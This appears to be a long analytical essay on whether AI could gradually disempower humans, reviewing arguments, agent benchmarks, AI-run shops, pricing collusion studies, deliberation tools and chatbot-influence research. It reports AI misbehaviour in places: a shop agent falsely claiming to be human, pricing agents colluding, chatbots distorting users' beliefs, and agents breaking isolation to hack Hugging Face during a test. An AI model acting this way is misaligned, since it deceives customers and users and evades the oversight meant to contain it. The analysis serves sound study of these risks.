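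Whether a government serves its people is also a separate question from whether it is democratic. Luis Martínez (2023) found that when Colombian municipalities gained revenue, public services improved more if the money came from local taxes than if it came from oil royalties. This is probably the closest test of the premise, because the municipalities share one national constitution. But the Gulf monarchies provide their citizens with free health care and well-paid public jobs despite hardly taxing them. The Saudi government did not need people's taxes, but it still needed them not to revolt. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the king announced about $130 billion of spending on wages, housing and other benefits.

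The Gulf states also show that being needed does not guarantee influence. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar, and the economy would stop without them, yet they cannot vote and their employers can easily replace any one of them. Cotton planters in the American South depended entirely on enslaved people and gave them almost nothing. Being needed gives people influence only if they can withhold what others need and bear the consequences. The premise of Kulveit and colleagues is therefore too broad. Their argument is strongest for countries where workers have unions, savings and votes, since those workers have the most leverage to lose.

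Oil is an imperfect guide to AI. Oil revenue replaces taxes, but an oil state still needs people to drill, nurse, keep records and guard its rulers. AI could replace many of these workers as well as the taxpayers, so its effect could be much larger than any measured in oil states.

### Conflict, collective action and reinterpretation

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the claim that losses of influence in different institutions reinforce one another until people are powerless. He objects that this scenario includes only self-reinforcing feedback, whereas societies also have feedback that counteracts change. For example, people lose their jobs, protest, and win limits on whatever displaced them.

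Jedlička thinks that Kulveit and colleagues miss this because they describe society as a set of systems and neglect theories of conflict. He expects people who live off AI and people who lose from it to form opposing political blocs. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811–12, to the farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and to Hollywood's writers, who struck in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. He also expects the outcome to differ between countries, since the European Union, with its tradition of protecting workers, may cope better than the United States.

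How people interpret events also matters. If the public blames AI for layoffs, it may turn against AI even if the real cause was bad management. If enough people take a forecast of disempowerment seriously, they might prevent it. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI alone.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, redistribution and cultural resistance, so it is not quite fair to say that they consider only self-reinforcing feedback. They argue that these responses could backfire or that competition would weaken them. But they dismiss revolt quickly, arguing that a state with advanced AI could foresee and prevent it. Duvenaud discusses conflict more and reaches a darker conclusion. He thinks that if a third of the population had no job and plenty of time to block roads, governments would restrict protest to survive.

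The historical cases support each side in part. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking a capital offence. Yet threshing machines did not return on their former scale after the Swing Riots, according to the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose study Jedlička cites. Hollywood writers won contractual limits on AI after a strike of nearly five months, when the studios still could not make their programmes without them. Resistance of this kind depends on leverage that AI may remove, so it matters a great deal whether people secure limits before they lose it.

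Rivalry between states may also slow AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage an AI project that threatens to give a rival dominance. But gradual disempowerment consists mostly of changes like a bank replacing its clerks, which are unlikely to provoke a foreign attack.

Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for years before any upheaval. His objection therefore makes the outcome less certain, but it does not show that institutions would keep serving people they no longer needed.

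### Whether relative decline does harm

In a January 2025 forum discussion beneath Kulveit's (2025) post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett accepted that people may lose relative power but questioned whether this would be a catastrophe. He argued that the English aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. People and AI systems could likewise both benefit from trade, he argued. He added that AI systems may have interests that count morally, in which case a flourishing AI civilisation could be good even if humans had little power in it.

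Another participant, Ian Turner, asked what people would have to offer once machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that people would own land, businesses and investments, and could live on these as retired people do now. In Barnett's view, the law would protect them, as it protects each individual today against the far greater power of everyone else. Turner replied that AI systems would probably manage capital better than people and end up owning most of it. He also doubted that the law could bind AI systems, any more than chimpanzees could have kept humans out of their forests by making a law.

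The comparison with retirement leaves out that pensions are safe because retired people vote and the people who fund pensions expect to grow old themselves. An AI system will never become a human pensioner. Barnett could reply that AI systems would want secure property for their own dealings, and that people would benefit from the same rules. That is possible, but the United States had strong property law in the nineteenth century and still broke its treaties with Native American nations when settlers wanted their land.

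Duvenaud draws the opposite conclusion from the same aristocrats, believing they ended up somewhat poorer in absolute terms. But their fortunes varied with what they owned. The Grosvenor family owned fields on the edge of London and became immensely rich as the city spread over them. Families who lived on farm rents suffered when cheap American grain arrived in the 1870s. The aristocracy as a class also lost the means to defend itself. The House of Lords lost its power to block budgets in 1911, and by 1919 the tax on the largest inheritances had reached 40 per cent.

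Relative decline did not ruin the aristocrats, but it left their wealth at the mercy of people who shared their country and language and had nothing to gain from their deaths. Barnett is right that a smaller share need not mean a worse life. But how well people live would then depend on the restraint of whoever holds the larger share, and on whether land and energy stay cheap.

Kulveit and colleagues do not settle the separate question of whether AI systems have interests that count. Duvenaud argues that people should keep control for now, because they could still decide later to give AI systems a large part of the future. 80,000 Hours also warns that the systems that replaced people might not be conscious, in which case nobody would gain from the change.

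### Whether owners and voters keep control

AI systems do not own companies or vote. Every company ultimately has human shareholders, and every elected government has human voters. Wiblin put it to Duvenaud that if people own all the AI systems, the profits flow back to people, who should be more powerful than ever. This is an objection to the claim that people lose explicit control over institutions as those institutions come to depend on them less.

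Duvenaud replied that kings once owned everything and became figureheads. He doubted that others would indefinitely respect a small group of people's title to a machine economy hundreds of times larger than today's if that group neither understood it nor contributed to it. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued similarly in 2025 that owning capital does not preserve power when new kinds of wealth are growing fast. But Duvenaud admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep collecting a small rent forever, and called this one of the vaguer parts of the argument.

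The objection is right about the law. A board that can dismiss its managers can also switch off its AI, and nothing in the scenario removes this authority. But this authority mainly protects owners, and the richest 10% of American households hold close to 90% of household-owned shares. If AI made shareholders more powerful and workers less so, most people would lose influence even though humans remained firmly in charge.

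Voters are therefore the more important safeguard, because a vote does not depend on having a job or property. Duvenaud doubts that voting will be enough. He expects every party to promise to protect jobs but fail to find a workable way to do it, because a country that slowed automation would fall behind the others. He also says that governments don't let people vote on such matters. For example, nobody held a referendum on building nuclear weapons.

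Voters have sometimes stopped a valuable technology. In November 1978 Austria held a referendum on its first nuclear power station, which had already been built at Zwentendorf. A majority of 50.5 per cent voted against it, and the plant never opened. Austria could do without the plant because it had rivers to dam and neighbours who would sell it electricity. A country that refused AI might lose much more, in income or military strength, and its voters would have to accept that loss year after year.

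## What has been observed where AI does the work of institutions

How soon a country faces that choice depends on how much of its institutions' work AI can do. The evidence on this comes from freelance projects, a few small shops, simulated populations and markets, and people's conversations with a chatbot. Nobody has yet observed a large institution run for years without people.

### Freelance projects

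*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents can do real freelance jobs well enough for a client to accept the result. It uses 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. One project asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of it. Another asks for an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for specified instruments. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average.

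An agent gets the client's brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's, and the agent passes if a majority think that a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The best score has risen quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
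| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Many of the agents' early failures were crude, such as delivering files that would not open or an eight-second video to a client who wanted eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations that built the index, reported the mid-2026 score in an update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The AI company Anthropic published the latest score on its page for its newest model, *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 per cent, about half as much.

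Agents also have more time and better tools than they did at first. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. By mid-2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their drafts. But a Claude model that already had more time and software still scored only about 4 per cent, so stronger models probably account for most of the rise in scores.

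Cost is no longer much of an obstacle either. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend at most $150 on a project, while the freelancers' median price was $200. But somebody still has to check the work, and AI does this badly. The Center's AI judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude, which a judge could notice only by opening the model.

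The index is limited evidence about dispensability because it leaves out much of what keeps an institution going. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, work that requires talking to the client, and teamwork such as project management. Brand and Burnham add that each brief contains everything the agent needs to know, which is rarely true in an office. They expect that people would still decide what to ask for and check what they get, even if agents scored very high. The index is better evidence about implicit alignment, because a freelancer whose job an agent can do for $150 has lost bargaining power even if the client still needs a person to write the brief.

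Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Brand and Burnham's analysis, has also tested models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models scored 65 per cent on average against the standards Epoch applies to people. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee, including the one that had passed 41 per cent of the freelance projects. Epoch is one small organisation judging its own kind of work, but this gap between completing projects and meeting the standard for an employee is what one would expect if a job consists of more than separate projects.

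Clients are still hiring people. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting, and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours. This benefits freelancers who can do the new work, but they may not be the same people who did the old work.

### Shops and a café under AI management

Unlike the freelance projects, running a business requires dealing with customers, suppliers and employees for months. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers' messages, while Andon Labs' employees filled the fridge.

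Anthropic reports that Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25 per cent discount although they were nearly all of its customers, and it sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. Around 1 April it claimed to be a person and told customers it would wear a blue blazer to deliver their orders.

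Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and additional machines in New York and London. Weekly losses became rare. One of the most useful changes was a rule requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weber saw much the same advantage in written procedures.

Making a second agent chief executive, with the power to refuse discounts, helped Anthropic less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, and the second agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it turned them down. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses, as would two copies of one model signing the repeal of a rule.

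People had to step in repeatedly. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also needed a person's approval to pay for stock. In June 2026 Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months the business had done so well that it became "a bit boring". Fortune's description of a business with "no human input" does not fit the phases that Anthropic documented.

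Andon Labs then opened businesses to the public. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, a local television report, an agent called Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it made mistakes in the work schedules and placed large orders the shop did not need. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reports that in September 2026 the shop was losing money, though its employees were content.

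The other business is a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona manages and people make the coffee. Mona arranged the electricity, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and found suppliers. In its first weeks, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Mona had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes for a menu with no tomato dishes. An Andon Labs employee blamed the model's limited memory, since earlier orders dropped out of the text it could take into account. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café earned.

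These losses are weak evidence of how AI managers compare with people, because many new cafés lose money and nobody ran a similar one under a human manager for comparison. The trials are better evidence of whether people are dispensable, because they show what people were still doing. People stacked the shelves, served the customers and rescued the agents from bad contracts. Andon Labs could also close a loss-making business by ceasing to fund it.

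People also made the final decision in at least one serious case. In August, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Robodebt had largely removed this kind of check. The reviewers had reason to look closely, because Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote itself, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

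How long such businesses will need people for physical work depends largely on the price of robots. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. They can compete with workers on cost in only 0.3 per cent of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent. AI might shorten that time by improving how robots are designed and made. For now, the power stations and lorries that the two flour-trading agents depended on still need engineers and drivers.

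### Conventions among language models

If AI agents did most of an institution's work, they might settle into habits that neither their owners nor their developers had chosen. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), with groups of 24 to 200 agents. In each round, two agents chosen at random each picked a name from a list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they did not. The groups converged on a common name, even though each agent could see only its own recent rounds and its instructions did not mention a larger group.

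Any name would have worked equally well, but the groups favoured some over others, even where individual agents had shown no preference in their first choice. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) calls such biases "untraceable to individual agents", but an example with invented numbers shows that this claim is too strong.

Suppose 1,000 agents choose between A and B, and 500 start with each. If they meet in random pairs, about 250 pairs will disagree. Suppose 40 per cent of the A users in those pairs then switch to B, and 50 per cent of the B users switch to A. Then 100 agents move to B and 125 move to A, so A has 525 users. After enough rounds, almost everyone uses A. Each agent's bias would show up in a test of how it reacts to disagreement, but not in a test of its first choice. The group's preference is emergent only in the mild sense, like the string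 quartet's harmony.

The experiment is good evidence of unintendedness, since no developer wanted a group to prefer one name, but much weaker evidence of closure. The agents in a group were copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't show what a mixed group would do. Ashery and colleagues also found that a few agents that always used a different name could get the rest to adopt it, and that the number needed varied with the model. The outcome therefore depended on what the agents were like, and it could also depend on whoever controlled enough of them to form such a minority.

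A name in a guessing game affects no one, so the agents had no reason to resist a change. A convention about which customers count as reliable would matter more, and the owners of some agents would want to keep it.

### When agents form a society

Lee and colleagues doubt that any existing population of AI agents is a society in the full sense. They propose four conditions:

1. Each agent pursues its own objectives, or its user's, even when these conflict with those of other agents.
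2. Common rules determine what agents may do and what follows if they break the rules.
3. The agents make their own decisions within whatever goals they receive.
4. Many agents interact over a long period, and this produces patterns that one cannot reduce to individual agents.

A team of agents that plans, writes and reviews a piece of software fails the first condition, because its members work only for the common result. Programs that trade shares by fixed rules fail the third, and Lee and colleagues would call them a society of the firms that own them. The bakery's and the mill's agents fail the fourth, since there are only two of them. The larger experiments each meet some of the conditions:

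| Population | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A simulation of 10,000 agents, which became polarised | Scale | Conflicting objectives, and rules other than the designers' fixed ones |
| The naming game | Decentralised decisions | Distinct objectives, and much complexity |
| Simulated markets | Conflicting objectives | Scale, and freedom to act outside a fixed procedure |
| Moltbook, a social network for AI agents | Scale and open-ended interaction | Clear evidence that agents, rather than their users, decide what to post |

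Agents on Moltbook post, comment and vote in large numbers, but a public post does not show whether a person told the agent what to write, and this is hard to determine from outside. A post cited as evidence of what agents do among themselves may therefore reflect a person's instructions.

The conditions are open to argument. The first counts an agent as a member even if it only serves its user. A population of agents could therefore qualify as a society while doing exactly what people want, so finding one that qualifies would not show that people are dispensable. The fourth condition is hard to apply because a pattern can surprise everyone and still follow from the agents' individual reactions, as in the example with A and B. If "irreducible" means that nobody could derive the pattern even with full knowledge of the agents, it is doubtful that human societies would qualify.

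Lee and colleagues' conclusion that testing agents one at a time is not enough is better supported. A developer who checked only the agents' first choices in the naming game would have concluded that every agent was unbiased.

### Pricing algorithms

Unplanned coordination matters more when it affects prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated two competing firms that each used a learning program to set prices. Each program started with no information about the market. In each round it received both firms' previous prices, chose one of 15 possible prices and recorded the profit. Over time it increasingly chose the prices that had earned the most. The programs could not send each other messages, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

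The programs nevertheless learned to keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues measured this by the *profit gain*,

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 if the firms compete fully and 1 if they do as well as a monopoly. The result was about 0.85. If each firm would earn $20 under competition and $30 under a joint monopoly, for example, it earned $28.50.

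Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices climbed back over the following rounds. Human cartels hold together in a similar way, because members expect undercutting to start a price war. The pricing programs learned to impose the penalty themselves, whereas the two shops that opened on Sundays needed a council to impose it.

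This took them about 850,000 rounds on average. A firm that changed its price once a day would need more than 2,000 years, so it would have to train its program in a simulation and hope that real rivals behaved like the simulated ones. The profit gain fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

Language models can reach high prices without being trained to set them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices over 300 rounds and told them to maximise long-run profit. The agents soon set prices well above the competitive level. When the instructions also included a sentence saying that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. A manager might add or omit such a sentence without realising that it affects prices.

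Lee and colleagues review later experiments in which agents chose how much of several products to sell and, without being told to, divided the market between them. One of these studies, by Marcantonio Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), found that curbing the collusion took strict enforcement of rules. Most of these markets had only two agents and a fixed procedure, whereas a real seller may face dozens of rivals and customers who shop around.

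The best evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu (2024) found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. There was no record of which stations used it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. They may have misclassified some stations, but the pattern matches what the simulations predict.

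The programs stayed under their owners' control and earned them more profit, as the owners wanted. The high prices were unintended only in that nobody had to decide to coordinate. Customers, who normally discipline a seller by going to its rival, lost influence. Regulators also lose a means of control, because laws against price-fixing mostly forbid agreements, and there was no agreement in these experiments. Society could still change this through legislation that applies to the whole market, such as restrictions on what pricing software may do.

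### Handing over judgement

People can also lose influence while institutions still need them, if they let AI decide what they believe or want. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer chatbot, Claude.ai, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Duvenaud, who had helped develop the argument about gradual disempowerment, co-wrote the paper.

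They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values. Suppose she wants to comment on a plan to clear a forest. A chatbot could lead her to believe that the forest is only scrubland, press her into ranking economic needs above wildlife when she feels otherwise, or write a comment for her that does not express her position. Losing a skill is not enough by itself, so a driver who relies on satellite navigation and cannot steer by the stars is not disempowered.

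Because a person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, such as a chatbot confirming a user's delusion. They looked separately for signs that harm had followed.

| What they looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
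| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

In the last group, for example, users had sent a partner or relative messages written by the chatbot and then regretted it, some writing, "It wasn't me." The rates vary greatly by subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those on society and culture, and fewer than 1 per cent of those on software.

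The figures could be too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. They are also approximate, because a Claude model classified the conversations on a four-level scale. In a test, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, a standard that counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. The study also has no comparison with how friends, astrologers or newspapers affect people's beliefs, so it does not show whether the users would have judged better without the chatbot.

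The study concerns individuals' ability to set goals, which is the first part of control. It does not test any of the four senses of independence. One woman who lets a chatbot decide whether her colleague is at fault has very little effect on any institution. But if millions of citizens took their political judgements from a few models, whoever trained those models could influence all of them at once. The study's most relevant figure here is the 5 per cent in conversations on society and culture, although that category covers much besides politics and the figure measures only potential.

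Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, especially after May 2025, and it rose even within the most affected topics. They could not determine why. Newer models may have contributed, but the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

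Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than of conversations in general, even when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Their ratings fell well below average only when they had acted on advice and regretted it. This is a difficulty for developers because companies use people's preferences to train their models, often through a *preference model*, a program that predicts which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues used one that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random.

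## How AI could strengthen human control over institutions

A program that predicts which answers people will approve of can also help them find what they agree on. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of such a program on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, the first large experiment of its kind. The researchers named the program the Habermas Machine after Habermas, who held that people who reason together under fair conditions can reach agreement.

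This kind of help would be useful because public deliberation is slow. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* gives the example of American patients, doctors and officials, who spent about 20 years working out a new rule for allocating donated kidneys. The essay explains the difficulty with a trilemma from the political scientist James Fishkin. Ideally, many people in a democracy would take part, their voices would count equally and they would think the question through, but a democracy can rarely achieve all three. Elections give everyone an equal vote but involve little deliberation, while a citizens' assembly gives a small group time to deliberate but leaves everyone else out.

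### The Habermas Machine

About five people each privately write a short opinion on a question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The program counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the top drafts. The group members then rank these drafts and criticise the winner. The program writes new versions in response, and the members vote again. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

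An example with invented rankings shows how the voting works. Five people discuss whether to lower the voting age from 18 to 16:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members | Lower it | Lower it for local elections only | Keep it at 18 |
| One member | Lower it for local elections only | Lower it | Keep it at 18 |
| Two members | Keep it at 18 | Lower it for local elections only | Lower it |

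The compromise has the fewest first choices, but three of the five members prefer it to lowering the age for all elections, and three prefer it to keeping the age at 18. If one draft wins every such head-to-head comparison, a voting rule such as the Schulze method picks it. Because members rank whole statements, the group also avoids the inconsistency of the court that accepted both premises and rejected the conclusion, as long as each draft is itself consistent.

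Tessler and colleagues compared the program with human mediators in 75 groups of six, choosing one member of each group at random to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the program's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. Members also agreed more strongly with the program's statements, even after the researchers allowed for their being about a fifth longer.

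This is a modest lead over amateurs, and professional mediators might have done better. The larger difference was speed, since the program needed seconds and the mediators needed several minutes. A program can also read more opinions than a person can. A thousand opinions of the average length in the experiment would total 65,000 words, which would take a person more than four hours to read. However, the groups in the experiment had no more than five members.

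The discussions also brought people's views closer together. In one sample, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent. People who only read one another's opinions, with no mediator, did not move closer together. Views did converge in groups that had preferred the human mediator's statement, so having a mediator may matter more than whether it is an AI.

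The statements also reflected dissenters' opinions. Dissenters made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average, and the researchers estimated that their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Even so, members' views moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The results were similar in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the British population. Over three weekly sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change.

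The program fails if it wrongly predicts what people prefer. In the voting-age example, suppose it predicts that the one moderate member would rather lower the age for all elections. A draft proposing that would then beat the compromise by three predicted votes to two. The members could correct the mistake when they voted only if the program had also shown them the compromise. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that such errors may be more common for people who write non-standard English or find it hard to explain their views. The program also doesn't check facts, and the online assembly, unlike most citizens' assemblies, didn't hear from experts.

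In Habermas's theory, agreement matters because people accept one another's reasons. But the program selects drafts for predicted approval, and the members never speak to each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. Tessler and colleagues answer that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of their disagreement. That is true, but such a statement gives a government less to act on than an agreement would.

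The Habermas Machine strengthens group members' ability to set goals, which is the first part of control. It also gives influence to whoever chooses the questions, since an assembly that discusses only the level of a tax cannot abolish it. When 51 per cent of an online assembly wanted a change in asylum policy, the result did not oblige anyone in the British government to act.

### Later attempts to involve more people

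A larger exercise took place in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025. Nearly 8,000 residents of the city and its county submitted about 4,000 ideas for its future on a website and voted on them more than a million times. Language models then summarised the results for local leaders. Far more people took part than in the British assembly, but they deliberated less, because most only clicked to agree or disagree. The participants were also self-selected, so ideas that nearly all of them supported did not necessarily have wide support in the county.

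People may be less willing to join a deliberation if AI helps to run it, especially if they are already sceptical of AI. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found this in a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, which Sharoff (2026) includes in a review of attempts to widen deliberation with AI in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*. The survey asked about imagined discussions, so people might change their minds after trying one. But if sceptics stay away, an assembly that discusses how to regulate AI will hear too little from them.

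Sharoff also describes iDem, a European project to help people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants take part. Its researchers judged that 92 to 96 per cent of the sentences they examined in European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. When their program simplified a sentence about life expectancy at birth in Scotland, it described how long babies there could expect to live and rounded 76.8 years to 77. The rounding does no harm here, but omitting a qualification from a benefits rule could cost someone money.

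AI can also summarise what citizens write to officials. Sharoff warns that a city council using AI this way may overlook informal comments, because developers usually train summarising models on news articles and official reports. Anyone who read only the summary would then learn mostly the views of people who write like officials. Residents would have more control if they could see the summary and correct it before the council voted.

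### Reading an agency's records

The Australian and Dutch scandals lasted for years partly because each claimant saw only her own letter. A language model could read hundreds of thousands of complaints, case notes and tribunal decisions and pick out decisions that seem unlawful. This would help with the second part of control, observing results, and give an ombudsman or a parliamentary committee some of the variety that Ashby's law requires.

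Such a tool will raise false alarms. In an example with invented numbers, an agency makes 400,000 decisions, of which 5 per cent, or 20,000, are wrong. The model finds nine-tenths of the wrong decisions and also flags 5 per cent of the correct ones:

- 18,000 wrong decisions, correctly flagged
- 19,000 correct decisions, flagged by mistake

An ombudsman whose staff can check 5,000 files a year would need more than seven years to check all 37,000. But a random sample of 200 would contain about 97 wrong decisions, which is enough to see whether they have a common cause. The tool is therefore much better at exposing a bad rule than at correcting every claimant's decision.

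It is less clear how much difference such a tool would have made to Robodebt. It could have brought together the unpublished tribunal decisions that rejected income averaging, so that they no longer looked like isolated cases. But the government had already received a legal warning, before the scheme began, that averaging might be unlawful. Claimants lacked a way to make ministers act on that warning, and an AI report would give them one only if a court or parliament had to respond to it.

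The agency would also decide what goes into the files, and if AI writes them, it can tailor them to satisfy the AI that will read them. An overseer that uses the same model as the agency may make the same mistakes. AI judges are also still lenient. In a test by the Center for AI Safety, an AI judge passed nearly three times as many freelance projects as human judges did.

Who gains control depends on whose records the tool reads and who receives its report. A tool that reads officials' files for the minister strengthens the minister's control over the officials, while one that reads the minister's decisions for an independent ombudsman helps the public. Governments will probably find it easiest to use such tools on citizens, as Australia did when it compared tax records with welfare claims.

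### AI delegates

Participating in public decisions takes time, and people with little at stake individually may leave decisions to those with a lot at stake. Suppose a change in planning rules would cost 10,000 tenants $50 a year each and bring one developer $400,000 a year. The tenants would lose $500,000 a year altogether, but if reading the proposal takes $200 worth of time, none of them will read it to save $50, while the developer will readily pay a lawyer.

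An *AI delegate*, a program that acts for one person within her instructions, might do the reading for $2. It could tell the tenant what the change means for her, write an objection and bargain with other people's delegates. Delegates could also keep up with decisions that AI has sped up beyond people's ability to follow, which is why Kulveit and colleagues suggest them. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt goes further and argues that giving everyone, early enough, a capable AI representative that truly served their interests would resolve most of the concern about disempowerment.

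The problem that Olson described remains even when participation is cheap. One more objection among thousands will hardly change the result, so a tenant may think even $2 is wasted. But delegates can make conditional offers, such as $5 towards a lawyer if 5,000 others promise the same. No tenant then risks paying for a campaign that fails to start, and if enough delegates agree, they raise at least $25,000 within minutes. Some tenants may still hold back in the hope that others will pay.

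Once comments take almost no effort, the developer can also have delegates write thousands of them. Planning officers would need AI to read them all, and a letter would no longer show that somebody cared enough to write it. Checking that each comment comes from a real resident would help, but the developer could still afford a better delegate than residents could.

A delegate also needs accurate information about what its user wants. Sharoff describes a project in which six language models predicted which policies people would choose. All six were more accurate than the assumption that everybody supports their own party's policies, but their predictions were better for liberals, graduates and younger people. Delegates that relied on such predictions would represent older, conservative and less educated people less accurately, unless those people corrected them more often.

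Asking the user for her opinion is safer but does not solve the problem. Language models tend to agree with the person they are talking to. Sharoff cites an experiment by Anthropic in which a model's "personal view" on the size of government changed with the politics of the user's biography. A delegate that did this might agree with a tenant who at first welcomed the new planning rules, and never mention that the rules would cost her $50 a year. A delegate that argued with her could sway her opinion instead, and a single company that supplied delegates to millions of tenants could sway them all in the same direction.

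Delegates would mainly give more control to people who already have something to bargain with. The tenants can vote, and they can sue if the council breaks the law. A docker whose port has replaced him with a machine has lost his main means of pressure, and even a brilliant negotiator can't threaten a strike on his behalf. Greenblatt's condition that delegates arrive early matters because they could then help people secure legal rights and property while their work still gives them leverage.

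### Rules for populations of agents

Delegates that deal with one another also need rules. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) begins with a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation on a security test. They found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to learn how the test worked. Someone checking the agents one at a time would have missed much of this.

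Törnberg derives seven principles for such populations from research on human institutions, and applies them to a scientific journal whose authors and reviewers are AI agents. Each principle can fail in its own way:

| Principle | Rule for the journal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Whoever operates an agent must provide reviews in order to publish | Superficial reviews, or an exchange of favours |
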